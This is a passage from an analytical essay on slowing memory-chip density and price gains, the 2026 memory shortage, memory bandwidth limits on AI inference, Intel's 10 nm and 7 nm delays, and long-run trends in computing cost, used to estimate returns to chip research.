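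At its fastest, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, growing about a hundredfold per decade. Patel and colleagues estimate that it only doubled in the decade to 2024. Averages over longer periods obscure this slowdown. *A Case for Transparent Reliability in DRAM Systems* (2022) finds that the capacity of a single chip doubled about every 2.0 years between 1970 and 2000 and every 2.5 years between 2000 and 2020. Manufacturers used to quadruple chip capacity every three to six years, but quadrupling the 8-gigabit chip of 2014 will take more than ten years, according to Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

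The fall in DRAM prices has slowed too. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* finds that prices fell tenfold every five years on average between 1957 and 2020, but that at the rate since 2010 the same fall would take 14 years. Dayo and colleagues say that the cost has been flat for over a decade. The estimates differ partly because DRAM prices swing so much that the choice of dates affects the result. Patel and colleagues report that the price of 16-gigabit chips was about $3 per gigabyte when they came out, rose to nearly $5, and was back at about $3 in 2024.

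DRAM is still improving. According to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), a wafer from Samsung's newest DRAM node yields about 70% more bits than one from a node two generations older, if the same share of chips works. Manufacturers also plan to stand each cell's transistor upright under its capacitor, which would make cells a third smaller and could fit up to 50% more bits into the same area. This gain can happen only once, because packing a flat array of single-bit cells any tighter would require finer lines.

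### How flash recovered

Flash stores data in the transistor itself. In most current designs, a thin insulating layer inside the transistor's gate traps electrons, which raise the voltage needed to switch the transistor on. The chip reads the data by checking whether current flows through the transistor at a given voltage. The data can last ten years without power, according to imec's *NAND flash, industry's primary storage technology*.

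Manufacturers first made flash denser by shrinking the cells and storing more than one bit in each. Each added bit doubles the number of charge levels the chip must distinguish but brings a smaller proportional gain in capacity. The second bit doubles capacity, while the fourth adds only a third. According to *On the Diversity of Memory and Storage Technologies* (2019), by the time cells had shrunk to between 10 and 15 nm, so few electrons represented each bit that errors became a serious problem.

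Flash manufacturers stacked the cells instead of shrinking them further. To build the stack, they deposit many alternating layers of insulating and gate material, etch narrow holes through all of them, and line the holes with a charge-trapping film and a silicon channel. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a gate layer. Because one pattern of holes creates cells in every layer, an extra layer does not need its own round of expensive lithography.

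Stacking also let manufacturers make the cells larger again. *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) notes that chips with 24 to 96 layers could match the density of the last flat generation with much larger cells. Larger cells hold more electrons, so stacking removed the cause of the old limit and gave manufacturers a new way to increase density.

Flash makers have steadily added layers of memory cells to their chips. AnandTech's *Flash Memory at ISSCC 2021* (2021) lists a 96-layer chip from Kioxia and its partner at 5.95 gigabits per square millimetre in 2018, and one with more than 170 layers at 10.4 in 2021. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) reports 332 layers and 37.6 gigabits per square millimetre. The newest chip stores four bits per cell and the older ones three. At three bits per cell, its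 density would be about 28 gigabits per square millimetre. With that adjustment, density doubled every 3.7 years between 2018 and 2021 and every 3.5 years between 2021 and 2026.

Stacking has limits too. Imec cites a projection of about 1,000 layers and 100 gigabits per square millimetre by 2030, which would require holes about 30 micrometres deep. Thinner layers would shorten the stack, but neighbouring cells would then interfere with each other and charge would drift between them. *Vertical NAND in a Ferroelectric-driven Paradigm Shift* (2025) adds that thin insulating layers can break down while the chip is writing data.

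Researchers at Kioxia have instead bonded two finished stacks of 218 layers each, as VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) reports. This avoids the need for deeper holes, but each stack needs its own processing, so it raises density more than it lowers the cost per bit. Imec expects the density of the current design to level off eventually.

The same change is harder for DRAM because a DRAM capacitor is about 1,000 nm tall, while flash layers are only about 40 nm apart. To stack many layers of DRAM cells, engineers would have to lay the capacitors on their sides, which takes up far more area. A stack would probably need dozens of layers just to match the density of today's flat chips. Dayo and colleagues describe three-dimensional DRAM as promising for density but say its cost is unknown.

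### The price of stacking DRAM chips

HBM stacks finished DRAM chips rather than layers of cells within a chip. The cells are ordinary DRAM, and the improvement comes from the connections. Vertical wires run through the silicon to a base chip, which sits close to the processor and exchanges data with it over many more wires than a circuit board has room for.

Ma and Patterson compare six generations of HBM. Between 2013 and 2026, the bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 to 2,048 gigabytes per second, and its maximum capacity rose from 4 to 64 gigabytes. Both increased 16-fold, doubling about every 3.3 years. The extra bandwidth came from twice as many connections, each running eight times as fast. The extra capacity came from four times as many chips per stack, each holding four times as much.

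HBM is expensive to make. Its vertical wires take up so much space that an HBM chip is about twice as large as a standard DRAM chip of the same capacity, according to Patel, Koch and Tanj. Stacking also reduces yield, the share of products that work. If each chip had a 99% chance of surviving stacking, 96% of four-chip stacks would work, but only 85% of 16-chip stacks. At 97% per chip, the figures would be 89% and 61%. Repairing a finished package is hard. A Micron engineer quoted by the newsletter Fireside Alpha says that 90% of the silicon in a GPU package is memory.

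In 2024, HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as standard DRAM. Ma and Patterson find that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025. They attribute the rise to taller stacks and denser chips, though strong demand for AI processors probably contributed. By contrast, an older type of standard DRAM became 46% cheaper per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025.

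Patel and colleagues estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 and more than 60% for the later Blackwell generation. At 60%, halving the cost of everything else would make the processor only 20% cheaper to manufacture. Stacking more chips can increase HBM's density, but *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) reports that the HBM roadmap shows no further density gains beyond 20 chips per stack, because packaging becomes too complex and expensive.

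### The 2026 shortage

Memory prices in 2026 are a poor measure of technical progress. The contract price of one 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). Memory per dollar therefore fell by more than 80% in less than a year. This happened because demand from AI data centres exceeded what existing fabs could supply, not because DRAM technology got worse. In the third quarter of 2026, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory sold had risen by only about 4%.

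Flash prices also rose, although flash technology was still improving quickly. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) includes a forecast that flash contract prices would rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, compared with 10–15% for standard DRAM. If technical limits had caused the shortage, flash prices should have risen less than DRAM prices.

Slow technical progress makes a shortage harder to end. Patel, Wang and Xie explain that manufacturers once got many more bits from existing fabs by moving to a new node. Density gains are now smaller, so manufacturers depend more on new fabs, which take years to build. HBM makes the problem worse because it uses about twice as much silicon per bit.

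Earlier shortages ended in a glut once new capacity arrived. After the shortage of 1993 and 1994, DRAM prices fell by more than 60%. The Taiwanese news outlet UDN (2026) reported that in late 2026 the research firm TrendForce expected prices to fall again in 2028 as supply grew and demand for servers slowed.

Until then, a given budget will pay for fewer AI systems. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash would take up 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Comparing years at similar points in the price cycle gives a better measure of the long-run returns to research.

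### What the differences imply for returns

The table compares the technical trends. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Chip type | Measure | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Components per area | 1969–2014 | 2.4 years | 29% |
| Logic | Transistors per area | Early 2020s | 4–5 years | 13–17% |
| SRAM | Bits per area, TSMC | 2020–2025 | 20 years | 3.5% |
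| DRAM | Bits per area | Fastest period | 1.5 years | 46% |
| DRAM | Bits per area | 2014–2024 | 10 years | 7% |
| DRAM | Bytes per dollar | 1957–2020 | 1.5 years | 46% |
| DRAM | Bytes per dollar | 2010–2020 | 4.2 years | 16% |
| Flash | Bits per area, at three bits per cell | 2018–2026 | 3.6 years | 19% |
| HBM | Bandwidth per stack | 2013–2026 | 3.3 years | 21% |
| HBM | Bandwidth per dollar | 2023–2025 | Falling | −15% |

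Calculating r from these rates requires separate figures for research effort on each type of chip, which are not available. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each make both DRAM and flash, and toolmakers develop machines for all kinds of chips. Still, r for DRAM density since 2014 is above 1 only if research effort grew by less than 7% a year, and 7% is about the long-run rate for the whole industry. DRAM's r may therefore be close to or below the self-acceleration threshold.

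DRAM's r has almost certainly fallen. If r was 5 when density grew by 46% a year, research effort grew by about 9% a year. For r to have stayed at 5 in the decade to 2024, growth in research effort would have had to fall to 1.4% a year, which is hard to believe because the industry was adopting EUV lithography. Patel and colleagues note that the first DRAM nodes to use EUV were not much denser.

SRAM and logic allow a cleaner comparison because the same manufacturing research serves both. Logic density grew about four or five times as fast as SRAM density in the early 2020s, so logic's r was higher by the same factor. A single r for semiconductors averages over components with very different returns.

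Flash is hard to reconcile with the idea production function's assumption of a constant β. An economist who estimated β from the final years of planar flash would have predicted stagnation and been wrong, because the method changed. This supports the view that a low r can be temporary. But flash engineers found a design that avoided the hardest step, while DRAM engineers have so far not found an equally cheap one. History doesn't show how much research it takes to find such a design, or whether one exists for every technology.

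### When memory limits an AI system

Slow progress in memory matters because AI systems spend much of their time waiting for memory. Ma and Patterson describe two stages in running a language model. In the first, called prefill, the processor reads the whole input at once, and arithmetic usually limits the speed. In the second, called decode, it produces the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and memory limits the speed.

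To produce each token, the processor must read the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. At 8 terabytes per second, reading 100 gigabytes of parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the processor can produce at most 80 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic is. Serving many users at once increases total output, because one reading of the parameters serves all of them. But the processor must also read a separate record of each user's text, which grows as the text gets longer. AI systems doing chip research would probably write long chains of reasoning, so they would spend much of their time in decode.

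A 10-hour task might consist of 5 hours of arithmetic followed by 5 hours of moving data. If arithmetic becomes ten times as fast and memory bandwidth doubles, the arithmetic takes half an hour and the data movement 2.5 hours. The whole task then takes 3 hours, so it runs about 3.3 times as fast. Repeating both improvements would speed it up by only another factor of 2.3, because data movement now takes up most of the time.

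If the processor could do both jobs at the same time, the task would take 5 hours at first and 2.5 hours afterwards. It would finish sooner than if the jobs ran one after the other, but the improvement would be only twofold, because the slower job determines the total time.

In the example, the tenfold improvement in arithmetic is 3.3 doublings, while the 3.3-fold gain in completed work is 1.7 doublings. If r were 5 for arithmetic, it would be about 2.6 for completed work. If the two jobs overlapped, r for completed work would be 1.5, which is below the self-acceleration threshold of about 1.7 for a cognitive share of 60%.

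The real gap has been somewhat smaller than in the example. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of Nvidia's processors on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold, or 0.65 doublings of bandwidth for each doubling of speed. The Micron engineer puts current progress at threefold for computing and twofold for HBM bandwidth every two years, a ratio of 0.63. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports a wider gap over 20 years, with peak computing speed up 60,000-fold and DRAM bandwidth up 100-fold, a ratio of 0.42. For work limited entirely by bandwidth, r would be roughly 40–65% of its value for arithmetic. Rising processor prices reduce r further, which is why Del Sozzo and Fleming's figures for bandwidth per dollar give an r close to 1.

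One proposed design change, putting memory directly on top of the processor, could narrow the gap here too. Dayo and colleagues estimate that the finer connections in this kind of stack use about 600 femtojoules to move a bit, compared with 2,000 for HBM. But stacking makes the heat harder to remove.

Another proposal, high-bandwidth flash, replaces the DRAM chips in an HBM stack with flash. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a 512-gigabyte flash stack can be read as fast as a 48-gigabyte HBM stack. *SlipStream* (2026) warns that writing to the flash stack would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than writing to HBM. Flash also wears out with repeated writing. Flash could hold a model's parameters, which don't change while the model runs, but the record of each user's text changes with every token and would have to stay in DRAM.

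## A case history: Intel's delays at 10 nm and 7 nm

Intel led the world in making logic chips for decades but lost that lead in the late 2010s, even though it was spending more on research than any other chip company. Its 10 nm node was at least three years late, and its 7 nm node was late too. Intel's executives had to explain the delays to investors, so they left an unusually detailed record of what the company thought had caused them.

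### Planned and actual dates

Intel had planned to launch its first 10 nm processors in 2016, according to CRN's *Moore's Law Delay*. In July 2015 it postponed them to the second half of 2017. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, said in Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015) that recent nodes had taken about two and a half years each instead of two. He promised "millions of units" in 2017, not samples, and expected Intel to keep its lead over its rivals.

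| Date of forecast | Node | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | 10 nm | 2016 |
| July 2015 | 10 nm | Second half of 2017 |
| Before April 2018 | 10 nm | Second half of 2018 |
| April 2018 | 10 nm | 2019 |
| July 2020 | 7 nm | Late 2022 or early 2023 |
| March 2021 | 7 nm | 2023 |

Some 10 nm chips reached customers in 2018. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) found one in a Lenovo laptop and measured 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.7 times the density of Intel's 14 nm node. But Intel was making few of them. In July 2020, it still expected its first 10 nm server processor at the end of that year and its first 10 nm desktop processor in the second half of 2021 (Intel, 2020). McLellan's *Intel IDM 2.0* (2021) described the node as "finally ramping".

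James (2017) reported that by December 2017 analysts had examined 10 nm chips from TSMC and Samsung but none from Intel. This comparison makes TSMC and Samsung look further ahead than they were, because Intel's 10 nm node was about as dense as their 7 nm nodes.

### Several changes at once

In Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Krzanich blamed the delay largely on an ambitious target, saying, "We think we bit off a little too much." Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as at 14 nm. Its target for 14 nm had been 2.4 times the density of the previous node, and other manufacturers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.0 times. Intel wanted such a large step to meet its cost targets, because wafers were getting more expensive to process.

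Finer lines could provide only part of the gain. TechInsights found that the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, fell from 70 to 54 nm and the smallest wire pitch from 52 to 36 nm. Together these changes would raise density about 1.9-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.4 had to come from packing the parts of each circuit more tightly.

Intel's lithography machines could not print such fine lines directly. EUV machines could, but they were not ready for mass production, so Intel used the older machines and multiplied the lines afterwards. In double patterning, a fab prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines. Two strips of film remain for every printed line, which halves the pitch. Quadruple patterning repeats the process on the strips, reducing a pitch of 136 nm to 34 nm.

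According to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* (2018), Intel used quadruple patterning for two metal layers and for the fins, the raised strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current. It used double patterning for the gates and four more metal layers. Krzanich said some features needed up to six layers of patterning.

Intel also replaced tungsten with cobalt in the contacts that connect transistors to their wiring. WikiChip Fuse explains that Intel did this because the contacts get smaller at each node, which raises their electrical resistance. Cadence reported that Intel also used cobalt for two layers of wiring and kept copper for ten others.

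Intel also placed each gate's contact directly over the working part of the transistor, which saved space but left less room for error. Designers had usually put the contact off to one side, so that a slight misalignment would not cause a short circuit with the source or drain. Neighbouring circuits now shared one inactive gate at their boundary instead of having one each. Intel marketed these space-saving changes as "hyperscaling", and WikiChip Fuse considers the technology behind the term real.

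### How small failure rates compound

Each change added ways to ruin a chip, and a chip works only if every step succeeds. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time, the yield is about 60% (0.95^10). With twenty such steps, it falls to about 36%. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, the yield after ten steps would be about 90%.

A chip goes through hundreds of steps, so each one has to be extremely reliable. Over 1,000 steps, a success rate of 99.9% per step gives a yield of only 37%, while 99.99% gives 90%. WikiChip Fuse reports that quadruple patterning adds four steps, so using it for the fins and two metal layers adds twelve. If each of those twelve steps succeeded 99% of the time, they alone would ruin 11% of the chips.

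The calculation assumes that failures are independent. But defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same chip and leave others intact, which raises the yield above the calculated value. Interactions between new steps can lower it. For example, a cobalt contact might work well in a test structure but fail when a patterning error has moved the gate beneath it.

Yield also falls as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. If 80% of small chips work and defects fall at random, only 41% of chips with four times the area will work. This probably helps explain why Intel shipped a 10 nm laptop processor years before a 10 nm server processor.

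Poor yield can cancel a gain in density. If yield fell from 80% to 30% while density rose 2.7-fold, a wafer would produce about as many working transistors as before. The chip that TechInsights examined did have the 2.7-fold gain, but buyers would not get much cheaper computing until Intel fixed the yield.

Making several changes at once also makes problems harder to diagnose, because engineers need test wafers to separate the effects of the changes. Each full run takes about 12 weeks, so a team that needs the result of one run before planning the next can do about four a year. Fabs save time by running experiments in parallel and by testing only part of the process, but some experiments still depend on the results of earlier ones.

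Krzanich told investors in April 2018 that Intel understood the yield problems and had worked out improvements, but that these would take time to introduce and test. If he was right, the remaining delay came more from that physical work than from a shortage of ideas. AI researchers could have suggested fixes sooner, but they would still have had to wait for wafers to be made.

### The 7 nm delay and the recovery

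Krzanich expected the 7 nm node to avoid these problems because it would use EUV and Intel had lowered the density target to 2.4. When an analyst asked why Intel did not skip straight to 7 nm, Krzanich replied that the lessons from 10 nm and roughly 80% of the equipment would carry over.

In July 2020, Intel announced that 7 nm yields were about twelve months behind its internal target and that the first products would be about six months late. Bob Swan, who had succeeded Krzanich, blamed a "defect mode" in the process (Bicheno, 2020, *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes*). He said that engineers had found the cause and saw no fundamental obstacle. Intel hoped to limit the effect on products by splitting processors into several pieces of silicon, which it could make on different nodes and join in one package. It also kept open the option of using other companies' fabs (Smith,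 2020, *Intel Reports Q2 2020 Earnings*). The first 7 nm processor for personal computers was now due in late 2022 or early 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

Swan's successor, Pat Gelsinger, gave a fuller explanation in March 2021, which McLellan quotes. EUV was still immature when Intel designed the 7 nm process, so engineers limited its use, which made the process more complex. The 10 nm delay then pushed 7 nm back, and by the time Intel was ready, EUV had become reliable. Engineers simplified the process and more than doubled its use of EUV. Intel had also blamed its 10 nm problems partly on the lack of EUV.

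In July 2021, Intel published a roadmap for regaining the lead in process performance by 2025. It renamed its 7 nm node "Intel 4", which a post on the industry forum SemiWiki describes as the company's first to use EUV.

By late 2026, Intel had only partly recovered. Its most advanced node in production was 18A. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan said in November that 18A yields had reached roughly 70%, up from "horrible" levels when he took over in March 2025, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reported progress on costs but unfinished work for outside customers. The foundry's quarterly loss narrowed to $1.9 billion from $2.3 billion a year earlier, an improvement that Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026) links partly to better yields.

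Intel also said it had signed its first outside customer for a version of 18A, but did not name the customer. ABC Money notes that reports from 2025 had already claimed a similar deal with Microsoft. TSMC's 2 nm node fitted about a third more transistors into the same area than Intel's competing node. Intel plans to start mass production at its next node, 14A, in 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*).

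### Research spending at Intel, TSMC and Samsung

Intel had a far larger research budget than its rivals. IC Insights' *Top 10 Semiconductor R&D Spenders Increase Outlays 6% in 2017* (2018) put it at $13.1 billion in 2017, about 22% of the industry's total and more than the next four companies combined. TSMC ranked sixth, so it must have spent less than $3.3 billion. The table adds figures for 2020 from an IC Insights release that TechPowerUp reposted.

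| Company | Research spending in 2020 | Growth in 2017 | Growth in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $12.9 billion | 3% | −4% |
| Samsung | $5.6 billion | 19% | 19% |
| TSMC | $3.7 billion | 20% | 24% |

Intel's R&D budget had almost stopped growing. It was $12.7 billion in 2016, according to IC Insights' *Intel Continues to Drive Semiconductor Industry R&D Spending* (2017), and only slightly higher in 2020. If wages rose by 3.3% a year, Intel's effective number of researchers fell by about 11% over those four years. When Intel postponed 10 nm to 2019, it said on the same call that it would cut spending on research, marketing and administration to 30% of revenue two years ahead of schedule. The cuts may have slowed the work of fixing 10 nm, but they cannot have caused the original problem, because Intel had chosen the density target years before.

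The research budgets cover different work, since Intel's also pays for processor design and Samsung's for memory. If Intel had spent a quarter of its 2017 budget on manufacturing processes, that amount would have been about equal to TSMC's entire research budget. Intel's larger total therefore doesn't prove that TSMC got more progress from each dollar of process research.

### A harder frontier or bad choices

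The delays could mean that manufacturing at the frontier had become harder for everyone, or that Intel had made poor choices and managed badly. If the main cause was the difficulty of manufacturing, rivals should also have fallen behind schedule when they attempted similar densities. If it was Intel's decisions, rivals that chose differently should have kept to their schedules, and Intel should have improved after it changed course.

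TSMC's record suggests that Intel's own decisions contributed to its delays. TSMC began mass-producing 7 nm chips, which are comparable to Intel's 10 nm chips, in 2018. It did so at first without EUV, so a lack of EUV cannot fully explain Intel's delay. TSMC had also introduced a 10 nm node before 7 nm, which let it solve some of the problems before taking on the rest. It started volume production at 2 nm in 2025 as planned.

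Intel's executives also blamed the delays on the company's own decisions, namely its density target and limited use of EUV. They had some reason to prefer this explanation, because a correctable mistake worries investors less than a technical limit. The 7 nm node fits the explanation less well, since Krzanich's assurances about it proved wrong even though Intel had chosen a lower density target. Intel's improvement at 18A, after it adopted EUV more widely, fits better, but Intel also changed its leaders and much else in those years.

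There is also evidence that new nodes have become harder to develop. TSMC kept to its schedule only while rapidly increasing its research budget, which reached NT$246 billion (about $8 billion) in 2025, 21% more than the year before. Its 3 nm node entered volume production in 2022 and its 2 nm node in 2025, so even the leading manufacturer was no longer introducing a full node every two years.

By 2020 only Intel, Samsung and TSMC could still compete at the leading edge. At the start of 2018, IC Insights had still described TSMC as racing against Samsung and GlobalFoundries, an American contract manufacturer. According to slides by James, GlobalFoundries had announced a 7 nm process with a gate pitch of 56 nm and a metal pitch of 40 nm, close to Intel's 54 and 36 nm.

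The shrinking number of firms shows that a new node had come to cost more than smaller manufacturers could expect to earn back. It does not directly measure how quickly ideas were getting harder to find. Most of the research behind a node costs the same however many chips a company sells, so a large manufacturer can afford a node that a small one cannot. TSMC's growing sales could therefore have driven competitors out even if research had not become harder.

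When firms leave, the industry may also need less research for the same progress, because fewer teams are solving the same problems separately. This would raise r for a while, but with three firms left, little further saving is possible. The industry has fewer alternatives if one of the remaining firms makes a bad choice.

The most likely explanation is that each new node required more research from every manufacturer, and that Intel also made its own task harder by attempting too much in one step.

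### Why one firm cannot give an estimate of r

Between 2016 and 2020, the density of Intel's newest node rose 2.7-fold while its research effort fell by about 11%. The ratio of the growth rates, r, is therefore negative, which makes it meaningless. Taken literally, a negative r would mean that Intel could have made faster progress by employing fewer researchers.

The same calculation for TSMC gives a very different result. Its research spending grew from $3.7 billion in 2020 to about $8 billion in 2025, or about 1.8-fold after subtracting wage growth. If its logic density rose by 30–40% every two years, r was between 1.1 and 1.4. Like the estimate based on Intel's research since 1971, this one leaves out other firms' research and depends heavily on one company's fortunes.

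The choice of dates matters just as much. If Intel had moved from 14 nm in 2014 to 10 nm in 2016, density would have doubled every 1.4 years, but 10 nm arrived in 2019, so the doubling time was 3.5 years. At the industry's long-run research growth of 6.8% a year, the delay lowers r from 7.3 to 2.9, although the density gain is the same. Density also doesn't measure performance improvements within a node. Krzanich said that better designs and refinements to the 14 nm process had raised performance by more than 70% since the first 14 nm products.

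The case also does not show what more research would have achieved. With twice the budget, Intel might have fixed 10 nm sooner, or it might have spent the extra money on the same overambitious plan. Comparing Intel with TSMC does not settle this, because the companies differed in density targets, customers and management as well as budget. An industry-wide estimate of r at least includes both Intel's spending on the delayed nodes and TSMC's progress in the same years.

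## The long record: successive computing technologies and physical limits

Intel's delays concerned one way of making one kind of switch, the silicon transistor. Earlier computers used gears, then relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), then vacuum tubes (evacuated glass tubes that control a current). Computing kept getting cheaper as each technology replaced the last. If this pattern is reliable, diminishing returns in silicon matter less, because researchers could move on to the next technology.

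### Computing costs since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices. His unit of computing power is that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. He rated machines built before the Second World War by how long they took to add. For later machines he used formulas that include memory, and then standard test programs. By this measure, the cost of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006, or 43 halvings.

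*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) and *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) track computing speed per $1,000. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers computing speed, data storage and data transmission, along with the cost of each, using only record-breaking machines.

| Series | Coverage | Finding |
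|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 253 devices, 1850–2006 | Little progress until about 1944, then very fast progress |
| Moravec | 150 computers, 1900–1997 | Doubling every 2 years from 1940 to 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s |
| Kurzweil | 49 machines, twentieth century | Doubling every 3 years from 1910 to 1950, every 2 years until 1966 and every year by 2001 |
| Nagy and colleagues | Six series, five of them starting in the nineteenth century | Shrinking doubling times in all six |

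All four series show progress speeding up, but at different times. Nordhaus's rates for 1910 to 1950 imply a doubling every 11 years, not every three. He warns that his pre-1945 figures may contain large errors, so the early part of any of these curves deserves little weight.

Nagy and colleagues tested for exponential growth at a constant rate and rejected it for all six series. They could not tell whether growth had accelerated smoothly or had jumped once from one constant rate to another. Smooth acceleration would suggest a general law, while a single jump could reflect a one-off event, such as the arrival of electronics.

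The acceleration has since reversed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s. In Nordhaus's data, the cost halved every 1.1 years from 1995 to 2006. Operations per dollar on AI chips have doubled every 2 to 2.6 years.

### The argument from S-curves

Kurzweil explains the long trend as a series of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as its potential runs out. Another technology then takes over, so the sum of the S-curves is a lasting exponential. He counts four successions, from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

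Moravec adds an example from the history of chips. In the mid-1970s, the smallest features were about 3 micrometres wide, barely more than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and experienced engineers wrote articles predicting the end of progress. Chips then improved faster than before. Engineers switched to light of shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators. Moravec says that many of these solutions had already existed in research laboratories for years, and that companies spent enormous sums on them once they urgently needed them.

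*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) also argues that S-curves fit only short stretches of a technology's record. It cites Henderson's 1995 study of optical lithography, in which an apparent flattening did not last.

Kurzweil claims less in his mathematical model than in his essay. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing in use. In the idea production function, with computing as the research input, this means that λ and β are both 1. The model is therefore exactly at the self-acceleration threshold, where a fixed budget produces steady exponential growth. Growth accelerates only because Kurzweil adds exponentially rising spending on computers. If that spending doubled every ten years, the growth rate should have doubled as often, but it has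 fallen since 2006.

### How strong the evidence for succession is

Four successions are a small sample. If each new technology had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, all four would still have done so one time in 16. Relays hardly count as a separate case, because Nordhaus's data include them only from 1939 to 1944, too short a period to show a rise and a plateau. The count also depends on how people divide the technologies. Nordhaus lists seven stages, including calculation by hand, and someone who treated many-core processors as a new technology would count more. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing segments after the fact.

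Nordhaus's growth rates allow a better test, because they show whether progress changed when a new technology arrived. The rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | New technology in the data | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | Electromechanical machines (1902), relays (1939), vacuum tubes (1942) | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | None | 45% | 1.5 years |
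| 1955–1965 | Transistors (1956) | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Microprocessors (1971) | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | None | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | None | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | None | 61% | 1.1 years |

Only the jump around 1945 coincides with the arrival of a new technology. Progress was about as fast after computers switched to transistors as before. The slowest decade of progress since the war came just after the first microprocessors, and Nordhaus could not explain it. The second jump came around 1985, 14 years after the first microprocessors.

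The table also shows no case in which progress stopped and a new technology restarted it. Vacuum-tube computers were still getting cheaper by 45% a year when transistors replaced them. Today, by contrast, the density of DRAM and on-chip memory has almost stopped growing, and no replacement is in mass production.

New technologies also coexisted with old ones for a long time. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators overlap in Nordhaus's data from 1902 to 1945. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes more quickly. Engineers built the first transistor in 1947, put transistors into computers between 1953 and 1956, and stopped using vacuum tubes in new designs a few years later. During such an overlap, nobody can be sure which technology will prevail.

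Forecasters did badly at predicting which technologies would succeed. In 1998, Moravec expected help from single-electron transistors, single-molecule switches and, more speculatively, quantum computers. In 2001, Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to end by 2019, favoured three-dimensional circuits, for example from carbon nanotubes, and also listed optical and DNA computing. Of these technologies, only three-dimensional circuits have reached mass production, in silicon and mainly for flash memory. Processors improved through smaller silicon transistors, parallel designs and shorter number formats.

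Moravec's price-performance forecast, at least, was more accurate than his list of technologies. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected it to buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, on hardware suited to neural networks. A $40,000 AI chip that performs 10^15 operations per second provides 2.5 × 10^13 per $1,000, which is a quarter of Moravec's figure and about 1/800 of Kurzweil's. Counting operations on lower-precision numbers would narrow the gap with Kurzweil's figure but probably not close it.

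### The missing research figures

None of the four series measures research effort, so r cannot be calculated from them alone. Computing costs halved about 41 times between 1945 and 2006. If research effort rose 1,000-fold in that period, r was about 4.1, and if it rose 10,000-fold, r was about 3.1. Either increase is possible, since very few people worked on electronic computers in 1945.

Before 1945, while computing technology was mechanical, r may have been below the threshold of 1. Manufacturers had built about 690 calculating machines by 1880 and 910,000 by 1920. Yet the typical cost of computing between 1900 and 1939 was only 37% lower than in the late nineteenth century. If research effort rose by more than about 60% between those periods, r was below 1.

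It is also unclear how much of the progress came from research. Engineers often describe progress with Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A study by Nagy, Farmer and others, covered in MIT News' *How to predict the progress of technology*, found that Wright's law and Moore's law fit past data equally well. When production grows exponentially, their predictions are nearly the same. Research effort usually grows as well, so its contribution is hard to isolate.

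### Why long-run returns can be misleading

The value of r can be much higher over a century than within any one technology. Suppose that a technology allows ten doublings, and that each takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Late in its life, r is about 1.7, and an eleventh doubling would take 58 times as much research as the first. But suppose the first doubling of a successor technology takes only four times as much research as the old technology's first. If every later technology follows the same pattern, research rises fourfold for every ten doublings, and the long-run r is 5.

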